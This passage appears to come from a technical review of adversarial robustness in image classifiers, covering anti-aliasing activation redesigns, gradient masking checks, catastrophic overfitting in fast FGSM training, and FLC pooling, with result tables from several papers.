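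Changes to activation functions can improve robustness for reasons other than reduced aliasing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports consistent gains from rescaling activations and does not invoke aliasing to explain them. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines how an activation function's curvature affects robustness. A gain from the quantile shift is therefore weak evidence that aliasing was the problem.

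### Accuracy with and without attacks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba trained VGG11, a simple 11-layer network, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs. They attacked each network with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD. For comparison, they trained networks on PGD examples under an L∞ budget, mixed half and half with clean images. Another comparison network blurred only the input image, with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets in levels out of 255:

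| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, ε = 2 (%) | PGD, ε = 4 (%) | PGD, ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.63 | 11.73 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Input blur only | 90.80 | 29.66 | 3.97 | 0.03 |
| Redesigned throughout | 87.44 | 61.67 | 25.71 | 5.65 |
| Adversarial training | 83.58 | 74.66 | 63.85 | 42.08 |

At ε = 2, a quarter of the usual budget, the redesign raised robust accuracy by 50 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by six. At the usual budget of 8, the gain almost disappeared, while adversarial training still gave 42.08% robust accuracy. VGG11 followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Its PGD accuracy rose from 30.58% to 54.75% at ε = 2 but only from 0.03% to 1.84% at ε = 8, and its clean accuracy fell from 86.48% to 83.13%.

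The redesign reduced clean accuracy much more on TinyImageNet. The redesigned ResNet-50 reached 48.53%, compared with 66.61% for the standard network and 55.57% after adversarial training. At ε = 2, the redesign raised PGD accuracy from 4.04% to 21.83%, while adversarial training achieved 45.41%. At ε = 8, the redesigned network's PGD accuracy was 0.34%. Adversarial training was better on both clean and attacked images, but it usually added 200–300% to the training time, whereas the redesign typically added 10–30% (60% in this case).

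The redesign looks stronger under one-step attacks. At ε = 8, the redesigned ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 classified 39.81% of images correctly under FGSM, seven times as many as under PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that the redesign beat adversarial training under the L2 version of FGSM at every budget in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. Their tables support this only for the two CIFAR-10 combinations. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training did better at budgets of 2 and 4 with both networks.

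### Which changes made the difference

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba divided each network into five blocks and changed only the first few to find out where the redesign matters. At a budget of 2, changing the first two or three blocks gave nearly the full benefit in every case except ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD. They suggest this is because early feature maps still resemble images, with neighbouring values closely related, so sampling theory applies best there. The result also fits measurements by Grabinski and colleagues, whose robust networks aliased less than standard ones in their earlier layers but not in the fourth.

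Another comparison tested the blurring, including the denser grids, separately from the quantile shift. For VGG11, blurring alone gave about as much robustness as both changes together. For ResNet-50, it gave much less, and the quantile shift had only a small effect by itself but added a good deal when combined with blurring. A substantial part of the gain in the table above therefore depends on the quantile shift, the component least connected to aliasing. The VGG11 result is better evidence for the hypothesis because blurring alone was enough.

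Even the blurring does more than prevent aliasing. Filtering around every ReLU removes detail throughout the network, including where no downsampling immediately follows, and the 18-point drop in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet suggests that some of this detail was useful. A fairer test would compare the redesigned network with one that loses the same detail but still aliases. The closest control is the network that blurs only its input. On CIFAR-10, blurring the input raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy at ε = 2 from 11.73% to 29.66%, so removing fine detail from the image accounts for some robustness. On TinyImageNet, blurring the input made almost no difference (4.19% compared with 4.04%), while the full redesign still helped.

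These attacks took the blur into account when computing their gradients, which is essential for a fair test. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) instead computed PGD perturbations for DINOv2, a vision transformer, without any blur. When they applied a stronger blur to the perturbed images before passing them to the network, its accuracy rose from 0% to 88.60%. The blur therefore disrupts an attack designed without it, but an attacker who knew about the blur could choose coarser perturbations.

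Perturbations against the standard network look like noise, while those against the redesigned network follow the image's edges more closely. This is what one would expect if fine noise no longer helped the attacker. However, perturbations against adversarially trained networks resemble the image even more, and those networks had no anti-aliasing layers.

### Combining the redesign with adversarial training

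Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also adversarially trained networks whose first two blocks they had redesigned. The redesign brought little benefit under L∞ attacks. At ε = 8, PGD accuracy was 1.0 to 3.3 points lower than with adversarial training alone in all four combinations of network and dataset. The redesign helped much more under L2 attacks, although the training had used only L∞ attacks. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under L2 PGD.

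| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 2 (%) | ε = 4 (%) | ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83.58 | 69.07 | 50.96 | 22.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, two blocks redesigned | 82.95 | 74.64 | 62.73 | 38.29 |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial training | 55.57 | 48.07 | 40.44 | 26.29 |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial training, two blocks redesigned | 57.01 | 54.98 | 51.74 | 47.10 |

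Clean accuracy is nearly the same within each pair, so this comparison is fairer than the one with standard networks. The pattern also matches the one-layer calculation, in which filtering increases the size of the perturbation an attacker needs when measured in the L2 norm but not in the L∞ norm.

The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is also plausible. By interpolation between the budgets in the table, adversarial training alone would reach 38.29% at a budget of about 5.8, so the attacker needs about 1.4 times the budget to get the same result against the redesigned network. On TinyImageNet the factor is about 3.6. In the linear calculation, one filtered stride could explain a factor of two, and two filtered strides a factor of four.

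Under the L2 version of FGSM, the combined network's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell only from 56.30% at a budget of 2 to 54.43% at a budget of 8. With adversarial training alone, accuracy fell from 48.38% to 32.78%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that both L2 attacks "appear completely beaten" in this case. Such a small drop may instead mean that the attack failed to find perturbations that would fool the network.

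### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking is one possible cause of such a failure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows how common it was. Improved attacks circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference that year.

That work also lists signs that masking is likely: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero, or a larger budget does not increase the attack's success. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of a passing result. As the L∞ budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, the defended network's accuracy under PGD fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and an even larger budget reduced it to zero.

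The redesigned networks pass the first check, since PGD always did more damage than FGSM. Their L2 accuracy falls as the budget grows, but very slowly on TinyImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not report the checks that could settle the matter, such as a gradient-free attack or one with a budget large enough to guarantee success.

Their paper does not define the unit of the L2 budgets, which makes the flat curves harder to judge. If the budget of 8 is an ordinary Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the results cannot reflect true robustness. A TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 3.5. An L2 budget of 8 would therefore permit every perturbation that the L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. PGD reduced the combined network's accuracy to 15.48% under that L∞ budget, so its true accuracy under the L2 budget could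 be no higher, but the L2 attack left it at 47.10%. If the unit is smaller, there is no contradiction, and small budgets might partly explain the flat curve. They cannot explain all of it, because the same budgets more than halved the accuracy of the network that used adversarial training alone.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba anticipate the suspicion of gradient masking. They argue that their layers are fully differentiable and behave identically in training and testing, and that a network with useless gradients would not have trained properly. This rules out the crudest forms of masking, in which a defence contains a step without a gradient or adds randomness at test time.

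But gradients can exist and still fail to guide an attack. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines masking to include gradients that are too small or too noisy, or that point in the wrong direction. A network can train successfully and still have these problems, because training follows the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack follows the gradient with respect to the image. In the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein examined, the gradient with respect to the image was almost zero until they rescaled the network's output scores.

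The quantile shift is a possible source of misleading gradients. The size of the shift depends on the ranking of all the values in a channel, but its gradient depends only on the one or two values at the quantile. The gradient therefore does not reflect how the shift would change if many other values moved. Gao and colleagues had a related problem with the median, which is the 0.5-quantile. Median filters slowed their attack on image resizing because many steps left the median unchanged, so they replaced the median with a smoother average when estimating gradients, and the attack progressed again. A similar substitution would be a natural test for the quantile-shifted ReLU. However, the gradient masking cannot be severe in general, since L∞ PGD attacked the same networks successfully.

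The L∞ results are therefore more credible than the L2 results, though 20-step PGD probably overstates them too. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an adversarially trained network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. A similar reduction would leave most of the redesigned ResNet-50's gain on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 but eliminate the 5.65% at ε = 8. The reduction could be larger for networks without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of nearly all such models to below 10%.

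## Aliasing during the collapse of fast adversarial training

During fast adversarial training, a network can lose its robustness within one epoch (one pass through the training images) while its architecture, data and training method stay the same. Studying this collapse gives a closer view of how aliasing relates to vulnerability than comparing finished networks, which cannot show whether aliasing causes vulnerability or only accompanies it. Grabinski tracked aliasing through the collapse and found that it rises sharply when robustness disappears.

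### Training against a single step

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step of the attack needs a gradient computation. A seven-step attack takes eight computations per batch of images, seven for the attack and one to update the weights. FGSM training takes two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured close to this ratio on CIFAR-10, with 105 seconds per epoch for PGD and 25 for FGSM. With speed-ups borrowed from a competition in fast training, FGSM training took about six minutes to produce a network with 45% accuracy under PGD at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. An earlier PGD recipe took more than 80 hours on the same hardware.

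Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if the attack started from a random point δ₀ within the budget instead of from the image itself:

δ = Clip_ε(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y))).

The step size α also mattered. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
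|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The two networks with 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to FGSM, the attack used in training. Nothing in the training loop reveals the problem, because the network still resists FGSM.

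Their simplest remedy was to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. This kept the first network in the table from collapsing and gave it a PGD accuracy of 38.86%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

The random start only postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robustness still fell to 0% at 10/255. They traced its benefit to shorter perturbations. For an image with d values, the average squared length after a random start is

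d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For α = 1.25ε, this corresponds to a change of about 0.89ε per value, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% PGD accuracy, close to the 45.60% reached with the random start (both with early stopping). For α = 2ε, the step size at which the random-start network in the table collapsed, the formula gives the full length √d · ε, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

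### Sudden and gradual overfitting

Robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020, is a gradual decline in accuracy on attacked test images as adversarial training continues. It occurs even when the training attack has many steps. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden fall to almost 0% in one-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also distinguished the two. Their remedy prevented catastrophic overfitting for up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still fell slightly when training ran beyond 30 epochs.

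The 2022 paper that first linked the collapse to aliasing called it robust overfitting. Grabinski's 2025 thesis, which repeats the experiments, corrects the term to catastrophic overfitting, though the old term remains in a few places. The correction matters because the thesis links the jump in aliasing only to the sudden collapse. A PreAct ResNet-18 was trained with PGD for 200 epochs, long enough that some robust overfitting was likely, but aliasing in its second and third layers stayed below that of an ordinary network throughout.

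### The jump in aliasing

Grabinski trained a WideResNet-28-10 and a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and recorded the aliasing measure and PGD accuracy during training. PGD accuracy fell to zero after 60 to 70 epochs in the wide network and after about 180 in the smaller one. In both networks, aliasing rose sharply as accuracy fell and then stayed high.

Clean accuracy peaked in the wide network just before the collapse and never fully recovered, but in the smaller network it increased immediately afterwards. The jump in aliasing therefore did not simply follow a general gain or loss in the ability to classify images.

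Both networks' average confidence also rose on clean and attacked images. Their confidence in the wrong answers that PGD provoked rose the most, from relatively low before the collapse to very high afterwards.

The network's greater confidence makes the curves harder to interpret, because a network can become more confident by enlarging its internal values, which also raises the aliasing measure. Part of the jump could therefore come from larger values in the feature maps, with no change in their mix of frequencies.

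The attacks' frequency content also changed. In epochs 179 and 180 of one run, AutoAttack's perturbations were mainly low-frequency, as they are against other robust networks. In epochs 181 and 182, after the collapse, they had shifted towards high frequencies. This is better evidence of a change in the frequency mix, because a perturbation's spectrum does not depend on the scale of the feature maps. The shift is consistent with the attack now exploiting folding, but also with the network having become sensitive to fine patterns, with or without downsampling.

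### Stopping when aliasing rises

Grabinski turned the jump into a stopping rule for FGSM training. After each epoch, the rule averages the aliasing measure over the main path and the skip connection of the second layer, where the peak is clearest. Because the value varies with the images in the batch, the rule compares it with the median of all earlier epochs. Training stops if

AM(now) > 1.33 · median(AM of earlier epochs),

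and the procedure returns the weights from the epoch before. With a median of 6, for example, training would stop at the first value above 7.98.

In five training runs, any threshold between 30% and 35% stopped training at the same epoch that a PGD test would have chosen. Grabinski picked 33% from this range using the same five runs, so the agreement shows that a suitable threshold exists, but not that 33% would work on new runs, architectures or datasets.

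The rule took 903 milliseconds per epoch, compared with 1,316 for the PGD test, which saves less than a minute and a half over 200 epochs. Training with FGSM instead of PGD saves more time, and either stopping rule allows that.

The thesis compares several training methods for PreAct ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Aliasing, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.29 | 0.00 | 12.12 |
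| FGSM, no early stopping | 90.85 | 7.05 | 9.31 |
| FGSM, PGD-based stopping | 80.16 | 39.76 | 6.14 |
| FGSM, aliasing-based stopping | 82.91 | 52.43 | 5.78 |
| PGD | 85.06 | 56.37 | 6.30 |

Aliasing-based stopping recovered most of the robustness of PGD training. Its lead of almost 13 points over PGD-based stopping is puzzling because the two rules chose the same epoch in all five runs. Stopping the same run at the same epoch gives the same network, so the two rows must differ in something else, such as the training schedule. The row for PGD-based stopping follows the recipe of Wong and colleagues, who reported a similar 38.86% for a planned 30-epoch run. The table therefore supports aliasing as a usable signal for when to stop training, but does not show that it is better than PGD.

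### Lost linearity and a single filter

FGSM finds the worst perturbation within an L∞ budget if the loss is linear there, because one gradient then describes the whole region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away, within the budget. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average of

cos(∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η)).

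A gradient alignment of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are almost perpendicular. When a PreAct ResNet-18 collapsed around epoch 23, its gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The one-step FGSM attack no longer found harmful perturbations, so training on its output no longer made the network robust to them.

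They then reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with four three-by-three filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. At a budget of 10/255, the network collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours, and had grown much larger than the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

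One filter can do this because of the ReLU. On a clean image, the filter's output was mostly negative, so the ReLU set most of it to zero. Slight random noise made nearly half of the values positive, and each value that crosses zero changes the gradient. For a network with only this filter and equal weights at every position, the alignment is c/√(a·b), where a and b are the numbers of positive values before and after adding noise, and c is the number that are positive both times. If 4 of 100 values are positive at first and 50 afterwards, including the original 4, the alignment is 4/√200, or 0.28.

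Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not discuss aliasing, but their filter suggests why it might rise. The one-dimensional Laplace filter −1, 2, −1 multiplies the amplitude of a wave of f cycles per pixel by 2 − 2cos(2πf), which is 0.59 at a frequency of 0.125 and 3.41 at 0.375. With a stride of 2, the faster wave aliases to the frequency of the slower one, and if both started with the same amplitude, the aliased wave is now almost six times as strong. The absolute aliasing measure would rise further as the filter grows. If this explanation is right, the loss of linearity probably increases aliasing as a side effect. The prediction is weaker for deep networks, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify any particular filters as responsible.

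The tiny network has no pooling layer, but its convolution may still downsample the image. The paper does not give the convolution's stride, so the experiment does not establish that a collapse can occur without downsampling. The paper's mathematical analysis divides the image into patches that do not overlap, which for three-by-three filters means a stride of 3. One calculation meant to resemble the trained network uses 100 patches, as many as a stride of 3 produces on a 32 by 32 image. If the network has that stride, it could alias heavily. Repeating the experiment with a stride of 1 would take little compute and would show whether the collapse can occur without aliasing.

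### Gaps in the decision boundary

Wong and colleagues suspected that one-step training shows the network too narrow a range of perturbations. FGSM started from the unperturbed image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network might learn to resist those changes but not smaller ones. Their measurements fit this idea, since PGD more often changed individual pixel values by intermediate amounts when attacking a collapsed network than when attacking a robust one.

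In 2021, Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee proposed a related explanation, which they called a distorted decision boundary. A collapsed network can classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassify it partway through that step. To prevent this, their method checks several points along the step and trains on a shorter step when that is enough to fool the network.

Lack of variety in the training perturbations cannot fully explain the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted the values in PGD's training perturbations to +ε and −ε, and the network still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The restriction did no harm as long as the attack found effective perturbations.

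The distorted-boundary account implies nothing about aliasing, because a gap along the attack's path can involve any frequency. But it does show a limit of the aliasing account. Folding is linear, so halving a perturbation halves the false frequencies it creates at the first downsampling step. Folding alone therefore cannot make half the attack step more harmful than the full step. Only the network's nonlinear layers can produce such a gap, even if they respond partly to aliased detail.

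### Labels hidden in the perturbation

After a collapse, networks classify FGSM-perturbed training images at least as accurately as clean ones, which suggests that they use the perturbation as a clue to the label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare this with a backdoor, a weakness in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern called a trigger. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a faint trigger for each class and that the collapsed network processes it along a separate pathway.

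To test this, they added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training normally ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the extra term, the network did not collapse and kept 14.76% accuracy. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also helped, but only until it collapsed again.

Features in the original images may play a similar role. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding faint, class-specific patterns to the training images could induce the collapse at budgets where it would not normally happen. Robust networks also rely partly on features shared by several classes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a score for this sharing fell to 2.1 after the collapse, which the paper interprets as almost complete forgetting of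 these features.

None of these accounts specifies a frequency, so none predicts more aliasing by itself. The backdoor account would predict it if the triggers were fine-grained. A pattern of random +ε and −ε values spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, and a stride of 2 in both directions folds three quarters of those frequencies. A network that learned to detect such patterns would have to let more fine detail through, which would increase its aliasing. But FGSM perturbations are not random, and a pattern shared by a whole class could be coarse. Measuring the spectra of the triggers that Zhao and colleagues extracted would show whether they are fine-grained.

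### Weights that drift unnoticed

The newest explanation attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of its weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

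Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w,

w(t) = w̄ + t · (w − w̄), with t running from 0 to 1.

For checkpoints after the collapse, this removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, mostly beyond t = 0.6. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% the whole way, so training does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Pan concludes that the weights drift out of the robust region by chance rather than moving towards a better solution.

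This explains why nothing corrects the collapse but not how the drifting weights affect the feature maps, so it makes no prediction about aliasing. Its timeline is much finer, however. Robustness fell sharply within only 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before that, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Measurements taken once per epoch showed no consistent warning.

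Aliasing-based stopping also avoids an error that gradient masking can cause in attack-based stopping rules, and this matters more than saving computing time. In Pan's results, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse while the ten-step attack was defeating the network, a clear case of gradient masking. A stopping rule that relies on a weak attack could miss the collapse entirely. Measuring aliasing involves no attack, so masked gradients cannot distort the measurement in this way.

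### Remedies that keep ordinary pooling

Several methods prevent or limit the collapse without changing how the network downsamples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. N-FGSM changes the noise added before the attack step. LIET, published in 2025, is designed to remove label information from the training attack.

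Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than eight points below its best. This works only if the average is still robust, so it cannot prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses robustness too. Pan therefore added loss terms that keep the network's outputs for clean and attacked images similar. With these terms, two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The timing of the reset was critical in one run, where a threshold of eight points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a threshold of ten triggered the reset an epoch later and led to 7.94%.

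The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The figures for all methods except Pan's own come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Pan and Yao. Each network is the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 |
| Method of Kim, Lee and Lee | 38.33 | 18.83 |
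| FGSM with random start | 43.09 | 21.42 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 |

The best one-step methods match PGD training with averaged weights while leaving every aliasing layer in place. Training can therefore avoid the collapse without removing ordinary downsampling, so downsampling alone is not enough to cause it. Aliasing could still be part of the mechanism if these methods also keep it low, but neither Pan nor Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this. If a network trained with GradAlign stayed robust while its aliasing jumped, that would be strong evidence that the jump is harmless.

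### What would show that aliasing comes first

Grabinski's curves cannot show whether aliasing rises before the collapse, because they have only one measurement per epoch and Pan's results show that most of the collapse can happen within a fraction of an epoch. The stopping rule triggered in the same epoch as the PGD test, so it gave no advance warning. A better test would follow Pan's procedure and record aliasing every few batches, measured as a share of the spectrum so that larger feature maps could not produce a false rise. If aliasing came first, it should increase before the FGSM and PGD directions start to diverge, several hundred batches before the collapse.

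Even a rise in aliasing before the collapse could be a symptom rather than a cause. Growing edge filters might first increase aliasing and later make the loss too curved for FGSM to work, without aliasing contributing to the collapse. Testing whether aliasing plays a causal role requires changing it while changing as little else as possible.

One could remove the folded frequencies at each downsampling step of a collapsed network without retraining it, much as Andriushchenko and Flammarion set a single filter to zero. If gradient alignment and PGD accuracy recovered, that would mean the folded frequencies had lowered them. The attack would have to account for the change, and a control should remove an equal amount of genuine low-frequency detail, since any disruption might interfere with an attack or the classifier.

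Another test is to run FGSM training on a network with a stride of 1 throughout, like the one Azulay and Weiss trained on CIFAR-10. If this network collapsed in the usual way, aliasing from downsampling would not be necessary for the collapse. If it stayed robust at perturbation budgets where a strided version with similar accuracy collapsed, the case for aliasing would be much stronger, although the two networks would also differ in how much of the image each unit draws on.

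The remaining option is to keep the downsampling but prevent the folding from the start of training, which is what FLC pooling does.

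## Cutting high frequencies out of pooling during fast adversarial training

FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the low frequencies of its Fourier transform. Grabinski and colleagues introduced it in 2022, after observing that aliasing rises when fast adversarial training collapses. They expected networks without aliasing to stay robust under FGSM training, and their first results supported this. In a 2023 repetition, the difference between FLC and ordinary downsampling was much smaller.

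### Shrinking an 8 × 8 map

FLC pooling has no learned weights and no settings to tune. For a map f of M by N samples, it takes four steps.

1. Transform the map: F[k, l] = (1/MN) Σ f[m, n] · e^(−2πi(km/M + ln/N)).
2. Centre the spectrum. The transform puts frequency zero in a corner, so the layer rearranges the entries until the frequencies run from −M/2 to M/2 − 1 in one direction and from −N/2 to N/2 − 1 in the other.
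3. Crop the spectrum to half its height and width, keeping the frequencies from −M/4 to M/4 − 1 and from −N/4 to N/4 − 1.
4. Undo the rearrangement and transform the small spectrum back, which gives a map of M/2 by N/2 samples.

(The paper prints a scaling factor in the inverse transform as well as in the forward one. Using both would make the output far too small.)

Take an 8 by 8 map that combines a uniform grey, a slow wave, a fast wave and a checkerboard:

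f[m, n] = 0.5 + 0.2 · cos(2πn/8) + 0.1 · cos(2π · 3n/8) + 0.1 · (−1)^(m+n).

Its spectrum has only six nonzero entries. The grey gives F[0, 0] = 0.5, the slow wave gives 0.1 at F[0, 1] and F[0, −1], the fast wave gives 0.05 at F[0, 3] and F[0, −3], and the checkerboard gives 0.1 at F[−4, −4]. The crop keeps the frequencies −2, −1, 0 and 1 in each direction, so the fast wave and the checkerboard disappear. Every row of the 4 by 4 output is

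0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5,

which is the grey plus the slow wave, read at every second position. A bare stride of 2 gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 instead. The fast wave has folded onto the slow one and raised its amplitude from 0.2 to 0.3, and the checkerboard has brightened the whole map by 0.1.

The crop is slightly asymmetric because it keeps the frequency −2 but not +2. Both belong to a wave at the new Nyquist frequency, such as 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. FLC pooling turns this wave into an alternation between 0.5 and −0.5, half as strong as striding alone would produce. If the wave shifts by one sample, the entry that the crop keeps becomes imaginary and contributes nothing to a real-valued map. The output therefore still depends on the shift at this frequency, although FLC pooling removes everything above it. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* stabilizes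 ASAP, the later variant of FLC pooling, with steps that include asymmetric padding for even-sized maps.

### The 2022 results on CIFAR-10

Grabinski and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 for 300 epochs and WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs on FGSM examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack took one step of 10/255 and then clipped the perturbation to the budget. They compared FLC pooling with ordinary downsampling, Zhang's blur, the adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues, and the wavelet pooling of Li and colleagues. All robust accuracies in the table are for the same 8/255 budget.

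| Downsampling | PreAct ResNet-18: clean (%) | FGSM (%) | AutoAttack (%) | WideResNet-28-10: clean (%) | FGSM (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.00 | 86.67 | 83.64 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 82.88 | 61.71 | 3.76 | 82.29 | 56.36 | 28.54 |
| Blur pooling | 86.24 | 78.36 | 0.06 | 91.40 | 89.44 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive blur | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.00 | 91.10 | 89.76 | 0.00 |
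| Wavelet pooling | 85.02 | 64.16 | 5.92 | 92.19 | 90.85 | 0.00 |
| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 58.25 | 36.69 | 84.93 | 53.81 | 38.37 |

Only FLC pooling kept substantial robustness in both networks without early stopping. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the accuracy of the FLC version of PreAct ResNet-18 only 1.7 percentage points further than PGD did. AutoAttack's perturbations had fine, high-frequency structure against the ordinary network but changed the image's coarse structure against the FLC network.

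The separate black-box tests add little because neither distinguishes the methods well. Grabinski and colleagues ran Square Attack by itself only at a budget of 1/255, where the collapsed ordinary network classified 78.04% of images correctly and the FLC network 81.40%. They also applied perturbations made for the collapsed network to other models. The FLC network kept 83.64% accuracy, and Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which uses ordinary downsampling, kept 82.03%.

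The early-stopping baseline for PreAct ResNet-18 is surprisingly weak, with 61.71% accuracy under FGSM but 11.82% under PGD. Training therefore probably stopped after the collapse had begun. In Grabinski's thesis, both early-stopping rules gave higher PGD accuracy with the same architecture and ordinary downsampling than the FLC network's 38.41%, although the training schedules may differ.

The FLC networks may have begun to overfit to FGSM. PreAct ResNet-18 was 20 points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD, and WideResNet-28-10 was 14 points more accurate. The gap was only 3.4 points before the collapse in the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked. The smaller FLC network also had an average confidence of 98.84% on the clean images it classified correctly, compared with 56.58% for PGD training. Grabinski's later measurements link rising confidence to the collapse, so FLC pooling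 may have only partly prevented the failure in these runs.

One entry for wavelet pooling must be wrong. The paper reports that PreAct ResNet-18 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 10.08% at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and 19.65% at an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy should be lower at the L2 budget, because it allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget allows. Even changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of only 0.22. The 10.08% figure also appears in the row for the wide network, which suggests a copying error.

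Blur pooling did not improve shift consistency in this comparison, which casts doubt on it as a baseline. Among PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained without attacks, consistency across shifts was 86.48% for the ordinary network, 86.19% with blur pooling, 91.47% with adaptive blur pooling and 94.46% with FLC pooling. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that blur pooling suits larger images, but Zhang's blur had clearly raised the consistency of a VGG network on the small images of CIFAR-10. Either residual networks benefit less from the blur or this comparison used a weaker version of it.

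### CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and ImageNet

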